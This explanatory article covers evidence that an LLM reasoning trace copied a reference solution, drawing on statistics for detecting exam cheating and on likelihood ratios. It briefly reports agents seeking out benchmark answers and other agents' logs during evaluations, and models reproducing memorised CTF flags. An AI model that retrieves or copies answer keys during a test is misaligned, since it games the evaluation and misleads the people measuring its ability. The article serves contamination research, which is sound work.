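# Shared mistakes and oddities as evidence that a reasoning trace copied a reference solution

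## What are the marks of copying in a reasoning trace?

A large language model usually writes out its steps before answering a hard question, and these steps are its reasoning trace. Developers train and test such models on questions that often come with a worked solution, called the reference solution, and a gold answer, which is the answer that the key of a benchmark (a standard test set) counts as correct, whether or not it is. Sometimes a trace contains the same typo, wrong number or odd variable name as the reference solution. Such matches are hard to explain by good reasoning, so they raise the suspicion that the model reproduced a solution it had seen instead of working the problem out.

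Take an invented problem. Seven boxes hold 12 pens each, and a teacher gives away 19 pens. How many pens are left? The boxes hold 84 pens in all, so the true answer is 65. The reference solution, however, reads:

> Seven boxes hold 12 pens each, and a teacher gives away 19 pens. We need the number of pens left. Split each box into two half-boxes of 6, which makes 14 half-boxes. Let zeta be the total. Then zeta = 14 × 6 = 86. The remaning pens are 86 − 19 = 67. Answer: 67.

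This solution has several oddities. It works in half-boxes, which aren't needed to count the pens, and it calls the total "Zeta". It gives 14 × 6 as 86 instead of 84 and misspells "remaining" as "remaning". The final answer of 67 is also wrong, but it isn't a separate mistake, because it follows from subtracting correctly from 86. If a benchmark used this solution as its answer key, a model that correctly answered 65 would be marked wrong.

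Real keys contain errors as well. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a public bug report about BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts for agents that search the web. According to the report, the key spells the novelist Tobias Smollett's surname with one t.

### Why anyone checks

Developers often sample traces from a model, keep those that end in the right answer, and train a model on them. When the model cannot reach the answer, a common shortcut is to show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there.

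Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested how training on traces written with the answer in view affects a model's performance. They had Qwen3-8B write traces for the same 935 maths problems under two prompts. One prompt showed only the problem, and the other also gave the correct answer and asked the model to arrive at it. They discarded every trace with a wrong final answer, then trained one copy of the model on each set by the same recipe. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1% and the other copy scored 78.9%. On the harder AIME problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. A filter that checks only final answers could not have detected the difference between the two sets, because every trace in both had the correct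 final answer.

Most of the damage came from asking the model to write towards a known answer; seeing the answer did little by itself. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the loss on MATH-500 shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3, and under two more neutral instructions it was about one point. The blind traces come from P(c | q), the model's distribution over chains of reasoning c given a question q, while the traces written with the answer in view come from P(c | q, a), where a is the gold answer. The copy of the model trained on the second kind has practised justifying a given answer, but at test time it has to find the answer itself.

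The other reason has to do with tests. In *DCR*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) compare a model to a student who, before an exam, may have seen reworded questions, hints about the contents, the questions themselves, or the questions with their answers. They trained several models further on such material. Training on questions with their answers raised the score of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 15.6% to 31.2%.

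But the questions without answers took it to 30.3%. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) similarly found that training an older model, GPT-2 Large, on fresh examples of the same task often helped as much as training it on the test items. So a suspicious jump in a score is poor evidence that a model copied any particular solution. Showing that requires looking at what the model wrote.

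### How a solution reaches a model

A model can copy a solution only if it had access to it, meaning any way in which the solution could have reached the model. The simplest is that somebody put the solution in the prompt, as in the shortcut above. This also happens in on-policy self-distillation, a training method in which a model writes answers and a second copy of the model, the teacher, scores them using extra information. One teacher prompt in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) supplies a reference and adds "do not mention that a reference was provided." With an instruction like that, a reader can't infer from the absence of a phrase such as "according to the reference" that the model had no reference.

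What a model can copy depends on how much of the solution its prompt contains. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares teachers that see the full dataset solution with teachers that see only its final answer, or only a hint about the method. A model that saw only "67" could repeat that number but could not pick up zeta from the prompt.

An agent with web access can also find the solution during the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using medical benchmarks, which exam-preparation sites and forums reprint widely. The agent could retrieve answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the older benchmarks. When it did, its accuracy passed 95%, and it tended to abandon its own reasoning in favor of the retrieved answer. In the BrowseComp audit by Pang and colleagues,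 the agent Agents-A1 sought out benchmark material in 11.2% of its runs. It got 91.6% of those questions right, but only 46.5% after the auditors blocked the sources. Some agents opened published logs of other agents' attempts, which provide much more to copy because they contain search queries and reasoning as well as an answer.

This route is easier to investigate because the log shows which page the agent opened and when, but opening a page with the answer doesn't prove that the agent copied it. One BrowseComp question was about the years in which a certain author worked as a probation officer. The agent guessed that the question came from a benchmark, searched for its exact wording, and found a dataset entry with the answer "1988-96". It answered 1988 to 1996, but it had already found those years in independent sources earlier in the same run.

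Finally, a model may have memorised the solution in training. The presence of benchmark questions or answers in training data is usually called contamination, which *CTFusion* (2026) distinguishes from looking up a write-up during the test. Memorisation leaves no log, so researchers test for it. *Reveree* (2026) uses capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles whose solution is a hidden string called the flag, and gives models each challenge's description but none of its files. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 still produced the exact flag for 7.4% of the challenges from the picoCTF collection, while no model produced any exact flags for another collection, NYU-CTF. The description does not determine the flag, so memorisation is by far the most likely explanation. For maths problems, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives a model part of a question, for example the first 60%, and checks whether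 the continuation contains the right answer.

A model may have memorised an altered version of the reference solution. Palavalli and colleagues list several forms of altered contamination, including paraphrases and answers without their questions. A paraphrase of the pen solution would probably lose the misspelling "remaning" but keep the half-boxes.

In all these routes, the shared feature passes from the reference solution to the trace. The rival explanation is that both took it from a third text. For example, an old workbook might count pens in half-boxes and call the total zeta. If the person who wrote the reference solution learned from that workbook and the model saw it in training, the trace could share both oddities with the reference solution even though the model never saw that solution.

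This is plausible because benchmark text can also appear elsewhere. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which searches very large text collections for exact matches, found benchmark items on the web. The benchmark's makers had taken some of them from there, other quizzes had borrowed some from the benchmark, and blogs and papers had quoted some as examples. Other matches were coincidence. Agents can also find a common source during a run. Wang and colleagues have a separate category for runs in which the agent finds wording specific to the question but not its answer, for instance in the article the question was based on. Anyone who finds a match therefore has to ask where the reference solution came from.

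### What makes a feature a mark

A mark is a feature of a reference solution that solving the problem does not require and that independent solvers rarely produce. A fingerprint is the combination of marks that a trace shares with a reference solution.

Both conditions matter, as a programming task discussed in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows. The task's hidden tests look for a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, and a correct repair could use another, so the problem as stated does not force it. But the name may not be rare. OpenAI grants that some models might hit on such a function unaided, and `get_annotation` is a fairly obvious name for something that gets annotations. In another task, which involves the Django software, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the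 description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its trace that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in 4.1. A name together with its release history is much harder to guess than a name alone. Even so, OpenAI traces the knowledge to Django's release notes, which are a different text from the gold patch, the human-written code change that serves as the reference solution.

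An investigator should measure the rarity of a mistake or oddity by counting how often it appears in control traces, which are written by comparable solvers known to have had no access to the reference solution. Lee and colleagues had control traces when they repeated their experiment with code. They found that 13.0% of the traces written with the reference solution in view contained a verbatim fragment of it early on, compared with 1.3% of the control traces.

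Comparable traces must also come from models with comparable training. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained on traces full of unneeded steps produced traces free of them only 40% of the time, against 99.9% under ordinary training. A model like that routinely takes detours, so only the particular detour through half-boxes of 6 could be a mark of copying.

Here is a trace on the pen problem that shares no marks with the reference solution:

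> Seven boxes hold 12 pens each, and a teacher gives away 19 pens. We need the number of pens left. There are 7 × 12 = 84 pens at the start. Taking away 19 leaves 84 − 19 = 65. Answer: 65.

And here is one that shares all of them:

> Think of the pens in half-boxes of 6. Seven boxes give 14 of them. Write zeta for all the pens, so zeta = 14 × 6 = 86. After the gift, the remaning pens number 86 − 19 = 67. Answer: 67.

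The first trace opens with the same twenty words as the reference solution, but thirteen of them come from the question and the rest are a stock phrase. Subtracting the 19 isn't evidence of copying either, because any solver has to do it. The second trace looks copied, even though, outside the arithmetic, it never shares more than three words in a row with the reference solution. A solver working alone might get 86 by accident or think in half-boxes, but is unlikely to do both, call the total zeta and drop the same "i" by chance. How unlikely depends on how often control traces contain each of these things.

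### Why the length of a match is a poor guide

Language models produce long stretches of predictable text, so a reasoning trace can share wording with a reference solution without having copied it. This makes the amount of shared text an unreliable measure of copying, though software can compute it easily.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model could finish verbatim when given the first half. After they deleted those passages from the training data and trained again, the new model still finished about 40% of them verbatim. Some had near-duplicates that remained in the data. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. When the researchers also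 removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exercise on another model and found that software licences and other boilerplate were prominent among the passages it could complete.

Shared wording between two models also doesn't show that one read the other's output. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked many models for a short description of a line of iPhone cases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The cause is unclear, but it may be overlapping training data, which would again be a common source.

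How surprising such overlaps are depends on the comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that Jiang and colleagues compare their similarity scores with those of answers to different prompts. Any two answers to the same prompt will score higher, since they share a topic, a language and a tone. The paper proposes answers to the same prompt that express different ideas as a fairer baseline. The same point applies to reasoning traces, since two solutions to the pen problem will always look alike next to a solution about trains.

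A small feature of a trace can be stronger evidence of copying than a long one if good reasoning would not produce it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) uses this principle to audit AI agents, checking whether their results follow a supplied correct value or a matched incorrect one. An agent that follows the correct value may have solved the task itself, but that explanation is much less plausible if it follows the incorrect one.

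A typo in the reference solution can also be evidence of copying, but only if the model reproduces it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) includes a memorised passage with a typo caused by a formatting cutoff. The smallest model reproduced the typo, and the larger ones tried to fix it.

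## Why do examiners look for shared mistakes?

Teachers' best clue to copying on multiple-choice exams has long been the wrong answers that two students share. In 1927 a researcher named Bird described a 149-question exam at which the supervisor suspected four students of copying. Pairs of answer sheets from students not under suspicion had an average of 4 identical wrong answers. The suspects had 17, 25, 28 and 31, and three of them confessed when they saw the evidence.

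### The argument and its weak points

Shared wrong answers are better evidence of copying than shared right answers, because two students who know the subject can both choose the right answer without copying. A question has several wrong options, so students working independently will often make different mistakes. If two students keep choosing the same wrong options, copying becomes the more likely explanation.

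The psychologist Claudia Stanny gave the core of this argument in Steele's *The Forum* (2001), when she told a colleague who suspected cheating that a multiple-choice question has one right answer but several wrong ones. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) use the same asymmetry in *Fighting Fire with Fire* to catch students who copy from chatbots. They look for particular patterns of error and ignore agreement on right answers, because a well-prepared student can get everything right.

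Copying can increase shared wrong answers far more than shared right ones. Suppose two students each have a 90% chance of getting a question right, and its four wrong options are equally tempting. Working alone, they will both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong option only 0.1 × 0.1 × ¼ = 0.25% of the time. If one copies the other, they will both be right 90% of the time, hardly more than before, but they will share a wrong answer 10% of the time, forty times as often.

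Each step of the argument has exceptions. Matching right answers can be suspicious if a weak student gets exactly the same hard questions right as a neighbour. A half-understood idea can also lead two students to the same wrong answer. For example, students who add before they multiply will all answer 14 instead of 11 to "What is 3 + 4 × 2?". Two students sitting next to each other could both make this mistake, perhaps because they had the same teacher, without either having seen the other's paper.

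The same example undermines the claim that there are many wrong answers to choose from, because the question has four wrong options but hardly anyone would choose 9. *Bellezza & Bellezza (1989)*, a guide to one detection method by the testing company Assessment Systems, gives a more typical case. Half the students get a four-option question right, and 30%, 15% and 5% choose the three wrong options. Of the students who get it wrong, 60% therefore choose the first wrong option, 30% the second and 10% the third. Two students who both get it wrong will choose the same option with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If the wrong options were equally tempting, the probability would be 0.33.

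On a hard question with a tempting wrong answer, a shared right answer can be more surprising than a shared wrong one. If each student has only a 10% chance of being right and the wrong options are as uneven as in that example, two students working alone will share a wrong answer 37% of the time and the right answer 1% of the time. A match is suspicious because people who didn't copy rarely produce it, and shared errors are good evidence only because they are usually rarer than shared right answers. So a mark of copying in a reasoning trace doesn't have to be a mistake.

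### Counting errors on two answer sheets

*Detecting excessive similarity in answers on multiple choice exams* (Wesolowsky, 2000) prints the answers of several suspicious pairs of students from a class of 348 that took a 50-question exam. In one of these pairs, shown below, a dot stands for a right answer and a digit shows which wrong option the student chose.

```
Student 14:  .22.1.....  ..21.2.1.2  .42......5  .3..2....1  .3..45.1.1
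Student 80:  .22.1.21..  ......21.2  .........5  .3..2....1  .2..45.1.1
```

Student 14 made 19 errors and student 80 made 17. They both got the same 14 questions wrong, and on 13 of those they chose the same wrong option. Examiners call these 13 the exact errors in common. The two students gave different answers to 9 questions.

The simplest measure comes from Harpp and Hogan, who published it in a journal for chemistry teachers in 1993:

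> identical errors ÷ shared errors = 13 ÷ 14 = 0.93

Harpp and Hogan treated any ratio above 0.75 as suspicious. Thompson explains in *Harpp and Hogan (1993) Response Similarity Index* that they chose this cutoff from experience, because pairs above it had almost always sat next to each other and pairs below it had not. Thompson warns that the ratio can easily flag innocent pairs, especially on short tests. If two students missed only one question in common and happened to choose the same wrong option, they would score 1.0.

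The ratio of 0.93 also overstates the evidence against students 14 and 80. The first 20 questions on this exam were true-or-false, so everyone who got one wrong gave the same wrong answer. Five of the pair's 13 identical errors were on these questions. Without them, the pair has 8 identical errors out of 9, or 0.89.

Harpp and Hogan's first ratio also ignores every question that one student got right and the other got wrong, although such questions are evidence against copying. In 1996, with Jennings, they replaced it with another:

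> identical errors ÷ questions with different answers = 13 ÷ 9 = 1.44

Here the cutoff was about 1.0. They recommended it for exams with at least about 30 questions and a class average below 80%, and only for pairs with six or more identical errors. After more than a hundred exams, they reported that it was almost always right.

Nelson (2006), in *Using Selected Indices to Monitor Cheating on Multiple-Choice Exams*, tried it on professional exams held at many sites. In the first, with 500 candidates, two brothers in adjacent seats had by far the highest score as a pair, 26.0. A larger exam, with more than 3,000 candidates, produced 40 pairs at or above the cutoff, but only 2 of those pairs had taken the exam at the same site. In a third exam, only one of the five flagged pairs had. Nearly all the other flagged pairs were false alarms, unless candidates at different sites had found a way to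 communicate.

Many of these false alarms involved high-scoring candidates. Two people who each get 50 of 60 questions right can't differ on many questions, so the denominator is small, and six or seven identical errors on the most deceptive questions are enough to push the ratio over 1.0. Nelson found that requiring ten identical errors would have removed most of the false alarms. The underlying problem is that neither ratio measures how often a given value would arise by chance.

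Error similarity analysis, which Bellezza and Bellezza introduced in 1989, calculates such a probability. Let N be the number of questions that both students got wrong, k the number of identical errors, and P the probability that two students who both err on a question choose the same wrong option. The probability of at least k identical errors is then the tail of a binomial distribution:

> Pr(at least k) = Σ C(N, i) × Pⁱ × (1 − P)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to N

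C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of N. If the options are equally tempting, P is 1 divided by the number of wrong options, so it is ¼ for the five-option questions on this exam. For students 14 and 80, leaving out the true-or-false questions, N is 9 and k is 8:

> 9 × (¼)⁸ × ¾ + (¼)⁹ ≈ 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,400

This result depends heavily on P, which reflects an assumption about how people go wrong. If the wrong options were as uneven as in the Assessment Systems example, P would be 0.46 and the probability for the same answer sheets would rise to about 1 in 94. Someone who forgot that the first 20 questions were true-or-false would put all 14 shared errors into the formula with P = ¼ and get a probability that is too low, 1 in 6 million.

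### Allowing for ability and difficulty

Error similarity analysis uses only the questions that both students got wrong, and it doesn't account for how likely each student was to get them wrong. It leaves out the other 36 questions on the exam. More elaborate indices estimate, for every question, how likely the two students were to give the same answer if they worked alone.

Frary, Tideman and Watts (1977), in *Indices of Cheating on Multiple-Choice Tests*, developed an early index of this kind, called g2:

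> g2 = (C − Σ Pᵢ) ÷ √(Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ))

C is the number of identical answers, right or wrong. Pᵢ is the probability that the suspected copier, working alone, would give the other student's answer to question i. The top of the fraction is the number of matches beyond the expected number, and the bottom is how much that number normally varies.

The formula gives more weight to unlikely matches, so it needs no special rule about errors. Suppose the other student got an easy question right, and the suspect had a 95% chance of doing the same. A match there adds only 0.05 to the numerator. If the other student instead chose a wrong option that the suspect had a 2% chance of choosing, a match adds 0.98. A match on a wrong option that most of the class chose adds little, because the suspect was likely to choose it anyway.

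Everything then depends on the probabilities. Frary and colleagues estimated them from the student's total score and from how the class had answered each question. Wollack's omega, from 1997, has the same form as g2 but takes its probabilities from item response theory, a family of models that estimate the ability of each student together with the properties of each question. In the model that Wollack recommended, the probability that a student of ability θ chooses option v is

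> exp(ξᵥ + λᵥθ) ÷ Σ exp(ξₕ + λₕθ), summed over all the options h

ξᵥ reflects how popular the option is overall, and λᵥ reflects whether it appeals more to strong students or to weak ones. Omega can therefore account for a wrong answer that mainly attracts strong students. According to Assessment Systems' *Wollack Omega*, few people use this model, and the company's software uses simpler ones instead that only distinguish right answers from wrong.

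The K-index, which the Educational Testing Service in the United States has used on the SAT, counts only identical wrong answers. It is another binomial calculation, but the probability of a match depends on how many questions the suspected copier got wrong. Holland (1996), in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*, compared its assumptions with real data and found that it usually overstates how often such agreement arises by chance, which favors the candidate. The index has no shared errors to count when the source made none, a case that Lewis and Thayer raise in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying* (1998). Wesolowsky concedes that no purely statistical method can detect a student who copies a perfect paper in full.

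The indices above need somebody to decide who copied from whom, because they treat one student's answers as given. Wesolowsky's own method treats the two students alike. If their chances of getting a question right are p and q, and a share wₜ of the class's wrong answers went to wrong option t, then the probability of a match is

> pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) × Σ wₜ²

For students 14 and 80, the method predicts about 27 matching answers out of 50, give or take 3. They had 41, which would happen by chance in about one in 97,000 pairs. A class of 348 contains 60,378 pairs, so one such match could plausibly occur by chance. Another pair in the class had 47 matches where the method predicted 26, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 7 in a trillion. The program flagged six pairs, and the seating plan showed that the students in each pair had sat next to each other.

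Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, gave a mathematical reason for counting every match, including right answers. They proved that if one knew each student's true probability of choosing each answer, the most powerful test would be to suspect copying whenever the total number of matches is too high. In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so they tested several indices on Colombian schoolchildren's answers to national exams. For each exam they drew 100,000 pairs of children who had sat in different rooms and could not have copied from each other. They set every index to flag one such pair in a thousand, but some flagged more than two in a thousand. They then altered the answer sheets to simulate copying, and a version of omega detected the most copiers without flagging noticeably too many innocent pairs.

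### What happened when students couldn't choose their seats

*Catching Cheating Students* (Levitt and Lin, 2015) examines a real case rather than simulated copying. In spring 2012, 242 students took an introductory science course at a leading American university. The third midterm had 50 questions with four options each, and one teaching assistant supervised it in a nearly full room. During the exam, a student reported that somebody was cheating. The professor asked the culprits to confess, later threatened to bring in Levitt and Lin to catch them, and did so when nobody came forward.

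They counted the wrong answers that each possible pair of students had in common, then used a regression to estimate how this number depended on where the two had sat. The average pair shared 2.3 wrong answers, and sitting side by side added another 1.1. Sitting two places apart added 0.6 if there was a student in between, but had no clear effect if the middle seat was empty. Students who sat one behind the other shared no more wrong answers than anyone else. Copying would produce this pattern, because the layout of the room made it hard to see the paper of someone in front or across an empty seat. If the cause were similar students sitting in the same part of the room, pairs sitting front to back should also have shared extra wrong answers.

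Neighbours also shared 1.2 extra right answers, about the same as the number of extra wrong answers. But the average pair already shared 31 right answers, and that total varied much more from pair to pair. The effect on wrong answers was more than four times its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the estimate, while the effect on right answers was only about twice. Copying produced both kinds of match, but the extra wrong answers were much easier to distinguish from matches that would occur without copying.

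To identify individual pairs, Levitt and Lin estimated how likely each student was to choose each option on a question, based on the student's scores on the other exam questions. For each pair, they multiplied the two students' probabilities of choosing the same option and added the products across all options and questions. This gave the number of matches to expect if the two students worked independently. They ranked all 22,791 pairs among the 214 students who had taken both exams by how far the actual matches exceeded the expected number.

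In the ranking of student pairs by shared wrong answers, neighbours were about 62 times as common in the top 0.1% as expected by chance, and about 12 times as common in the next 0.4%. By chance, less than one neighbouring pair would be expected in these two groups combined, but they contained about 9% of all neighbouring pairs, involving 18 students. Ranking the pairs by shared right answers identified four neighbouring pairs, two of them already found from wrong answers. Checking pairs with one student between them added three more suspects. Levitt and Lin concluded that at least 10% of the class had cheated in a way that statistics could detect.

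But neighbours are often friends, and friends study together. The final exam was used to test whether this explained the shared errors. Students chose their seats as usual, expecting to take the exam there. The organisers recorded the choices, then moved everyone to random seats. If studying together caused the shared errors, students who had chosen adjacent seats should still have made the same mistakes after the move. They didn't, and neither did the students who ended up next to each other.

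The right answers on the final were harder to interpret. Students who had wanted to sit together were over-represented among the pairs that shared the most unexpected right answers, which may mean that studying together produces shared knowledge. But students randomly seated next to each other were also over-represented, and Levitt and Lin suspect that about four students still cheated.

We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the random seating, because the final exam also had four supervisors instead of one and two versions with the questions in different orders, and the students knew the professor had threatened to call in experts. Still, the comparison between chosen and assigned seats doesn't depend on which precaution worked, and it is the study's best evidence that friendship and shared revision didn't cause the matches on the midterm.

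Confessions also provide some direct confirmation. The professor gave the dean's office the names of the six most suspicious pairs, and four of the twelve students confessed before their hearing. The dean's office then cancelled the hearing under pressure from parents, so nobody established what the other eight had done.

### Objections from testing experts

Error similarity analysis has a poor reputation among specialists. The Assessment Systems guide quotes Gregory Cizek, who noted in a 1999 book that the professional literature had not strongly recommended it. Cizek cites Frary's complaints that it ignores matching right answers, overall performance and how attractive particular wrong options are. He also cites two comparisons in which it was the least effective of three indices.

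The complaint about attractive options is serious, as the change from 1 in 9,400 to 1 in 94 shows, but easy to address. An examiner can calculate P from how often the class chose each wrong option, and the Assessment Systems software offers this as an alternative to assuming that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Indices such as g2 and omega deal with the other two complaints.

The method can also supplement other evidence. Poole, Copp and Musch (2023), in *A straightforward graphical/statistical approach to help substantiate cheating on multiple-choice examinations*, describe an exam at which three supervisors independently noticed a possible violation by the same two students. Error similarity analysis then put the probability of their identical errors at less than 1 in 100,000. The supervisors had already identified the pair, so Poole and colleagues did not have to search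 the whole class for the most unusual one, but they could not tell whether one student had copied from the other or the two had worked together.

No index can prove copying by itself, however good its model is. It can show that independent work would rarely produce such a match, but the match may still have another cause. Suppose two students both skip a line on the answer sheet at question 20. If each then puts the right answers on the wrong lines, they will share a long run of identical errors without having looked at each other. Romero and colleagues mention two other innocent causes, similar education and chance, and add that the probabilities will be misleading if the model behind them is wrong. They say an index should only raise a flag. In Colombia, when a room has many flags, the authorities make everyone in it retake the exam under stricter supervision.

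Wesolowsky replies that witnesses make mistakes too, so it is unfair to contrast "statistical" evidence with "real" evidence as if only the statistical kind could convict the innocent. He also answers the most common defence, that two students gave the same answers because they studied together. Many students study together, but very few can sit next to each other. If studying together were enough to make the program flag a pair, it should have flagged many pairs who sat far apart. It flagged only one such pair in 40 or more classes, and that case was borderline.

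This reply is convincing about joint study on ordinary exams, and Levitt and Lin's random seating supports it because the seating plan is separate evidence about who could have copied. Without such evidence, an investigator has only an improbable match and a list of possible causes. Wesolowsky would rarely use his program to charge students with cheating, because he argues that a university can prevent this kind of cheating with random seating and several versions of the exam.

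### From answer sheets to written solutions

Shared errors can also expose copying when students write their own answers. *A Tool for the Discovery of Academic Misconduct in Online Assessments* (Gordon and McDougall, 2023) describes a take-home engineering exam on which 29 of the 59 questions were fill-in-the-blank. The instructors became suspicious when they saw the same unusual wrong answers on several papers. They searched activity logs for pairs of students who stood out for working on the same questions at the same time, then checked those pairs' answers. They found convincing evidence against 42 of the 152 students. When the instructors offered a lighter penalty for confessing, 87 students admitted to working together.

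Written solutions can also contain suspicious features that aren't errors. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) describes a take-home midterm that an economics professor at Brown University set in 2026, on which the average mark was 96 out of 100. Many students proved one result by the same convoluted argument by contradiction, although a short direct proof was standard. ChatGPT produced the same argument when the professor gave it the questions. The shared argument was evidence that the students had used a common source. A multiple-choice exam would not have revealed it, because they would all have ticked the same right answer. Study partners also handed in nearly identical papers with identical errors, which may mean that they copied from each other.

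The scores were much less informative than the papers. Average marks fell to 49 on the supervised final exam, and students' marks on the two exams were almost unrelated. Topaz and Bahl show that AI use could explain this, but so could a final that tested different material. Nobody can tell from the scores which students cheated, if any did.

Several parts of the examiners' method also apply to reasoning traces. Romero and colleagues measured false alarms using pairs of students from different rooms, and control traces serve the same purpose. Indices that treat one student's answers as given are also suitable, because the reference solution is fixed and we only need to estimate how likely the model was to reproduce the solution's features independently.

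Unlike an exam question, a trace has no printed list of wrong options, but some wrong answers are still more likely than others. The reference solution to the pen problem says that 14 × 6 = 86. A model could in principle have written any other number, but a slip that puts one digit wrong is much more likely than an answer of 4,317, and some slips of that kind are more common than others. A chance match on 86 is therefore more likely than it would be if all wrong numbers were equally likely. The investigator has to learn from control traces which errors solvers make, and how often.

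The investigator also has to decide what counts as the same mistake. Two students who tick option 3 have clearly given the same answer, but two solutions to the pen problem might both get the multiplication wrong and write 86 and 74, or both write 86 for different reasons. "Wrote 14 × 6 = 86" is much rarer than "made a slip in the multiplication", so an investigator who defines the mistake after seeing the match can make the match look rarer by choosing a narrower definition.

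Errors in a trace are also less independent than answers on an exam. A student who gets question 12 wrong can start afresh on question 13, but the 67 in the pen solution follows from the 86. Multiplying the probabilities of these two errors as if they were independent would count one slip twice.

Finally, the sample of control traces may be too small to contain a rare error. Examiners could use hundreds of students' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was, and the exam listed every option even if nobody chose it. If an investigator collects 100 control traces and none contains 86, the true rate could still be 1 in 100, because a sample of that size would miss such an error more than a third of the time.

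## How is the strength of a match calculated?

To calculate the strength of a match, an investigator compares how often the shared feature appears in traces that copied the reference solution with how often it appears in traces that didn't. Forensic scientists do the same with DNA matches, and they call the result a likelihood ratio:

> likelihood ratio = P(match | copied) ÷ P(match | not copied)

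If the ratio is 30, the match is 30 times more probable if the model copied. The probability that it did copy also depends on how plausible copying was before anyone saw the match. Bayes' rule combines the two:

> odds after the match = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) explains that in court, the forensic expert should report only the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury should multiply it by prior odds based on the rest of the evidence. Someone investigating a reasoning trace usually has to supply both the ratio and the prior odds.

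### The pen problem with invented counts

Suppose an investigator has 2,000 control traces on the pen problem and another set from models that certainly had access to the reference solution. The figures in this table are invented.

| Mark | Control traces | Traces with access |
|---|---|---|
| Detour through half-boxes | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 60% |
| The name "zeta" | 4 of 2,000 (0.2%) | 30% |
| Detour and "zeta" together | 3 of 2,000 (0.15%) | 24% |
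| The typo "remaning" | 0 of 2,000 | 15% |

The detour has a likelihood ratio of 60% ÷ 2% = 30. If the investigator initially thinks one trace in 100 had access, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A trace with the detour then has odds of 30 to 99, which is a probability of 30 ÷ 129, or about 23%.

Nobody can observe copying directly, so the 60% comes from traces where the model had access to the solution, and the 23% is strictly the probability that the model had access rather than that it copied. The two probabilities are close here. A model that had the solution but ignored it would presumably take the detour about 2% of the time, like the controls, so copying must explain nearly all of the 60%.

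The prior odds matter as much as the ratio. In the BrowseComp audit, Agents-A1 sought out benchmark material in 11.2% of its runs. An investigator who expected access that often would start from odds of about 1 to 8, and the same detour would raise the probability of access to 79%.

A feature that is common in traces with access to the reference solution isn't evidence of copying if it's just as common in traces without access. Similarly, Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an attack can't distinguish unsafe models from safe ones if it succeeds on 90% of both. In the pen problem, nearly every trace subtracts 19, so the ratio for that step is about 1.

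### The prosecutor's fallacy

Only 2% of control traces take the detour, so the probability of a match is about 2% if the model didn't copy. Treating this as the probability that the model didn't copy if there is a match is called the prosecutor's fallacy. It leads to the mistaken conclusion that a trace with the detour has a 98% chance of being copied.

Among 10,000 traces, 100 were written with access to the reference solution, and 60 of those take the detour. The other 9,900 were written without access, and 2% of them, or 198, also take the detour. Of the 258 traces that take the detour, then, only 60 were written with access.

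The same mistake has occurred in court with much smaller probabilities. The Open University's teaching material uses *R v Deen*, a British rape case. A DNA expert put the probability of a match at 1 in 3 million, then wrongly concluded that this was also the probability that the DNA came from someone other than the defendant. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction.

In a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, witnesses described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a Black man with a beard and moustache in a yellow car. The prosecutor multiplied six guessed probabilities, including 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car and 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache. He got one chance in 12 million that a random couple would fit, and presented it as the chance that the defendants were innocent. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Sullivan (1968), in *People v. Collins*, who wrote the court's opinion,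 pointed out that the prosecutor's own figures implied a chance of over 40% that at least one other couple fitted the description. (This assumes a pool of about 12 million couples, in which the expected number of matches is one but two or more would be quite common.)

Reporting a likelihood ratio doesn't prevent the fallacy. Cuellar describes a murder case in which police found a zipper pull in the defendant's garden that was consistent with one missing from the victim's jacket. A shop had ordered 5 million such zippers, and Cuellar guesses that the state contained 100 times as many that didn't match. The likelihood ratio is then 101. A juror who took that as the odds that the pull came from the jacket would be assuming prior odds of 1 to 1. If every pull in the state was equally likely to be the victim's, the prior odds were about 1 to 505 million, and the match raises them only to about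 1 to 5 million. A juror with other evidence against the defendant would start with much higher prior odds, but would still need to combine them with the ratio to judge whether the pull came from the jacket.

### Why you can't just multiply the ratios

Now suppose the suspect trace takes the detour and also calls the total zeta. The name alone has a ratio of 30% ÷ 0.2% = 150. Multiplying the ratios gives 30 × 150 = 4,500, which turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into a probability of about 98%.

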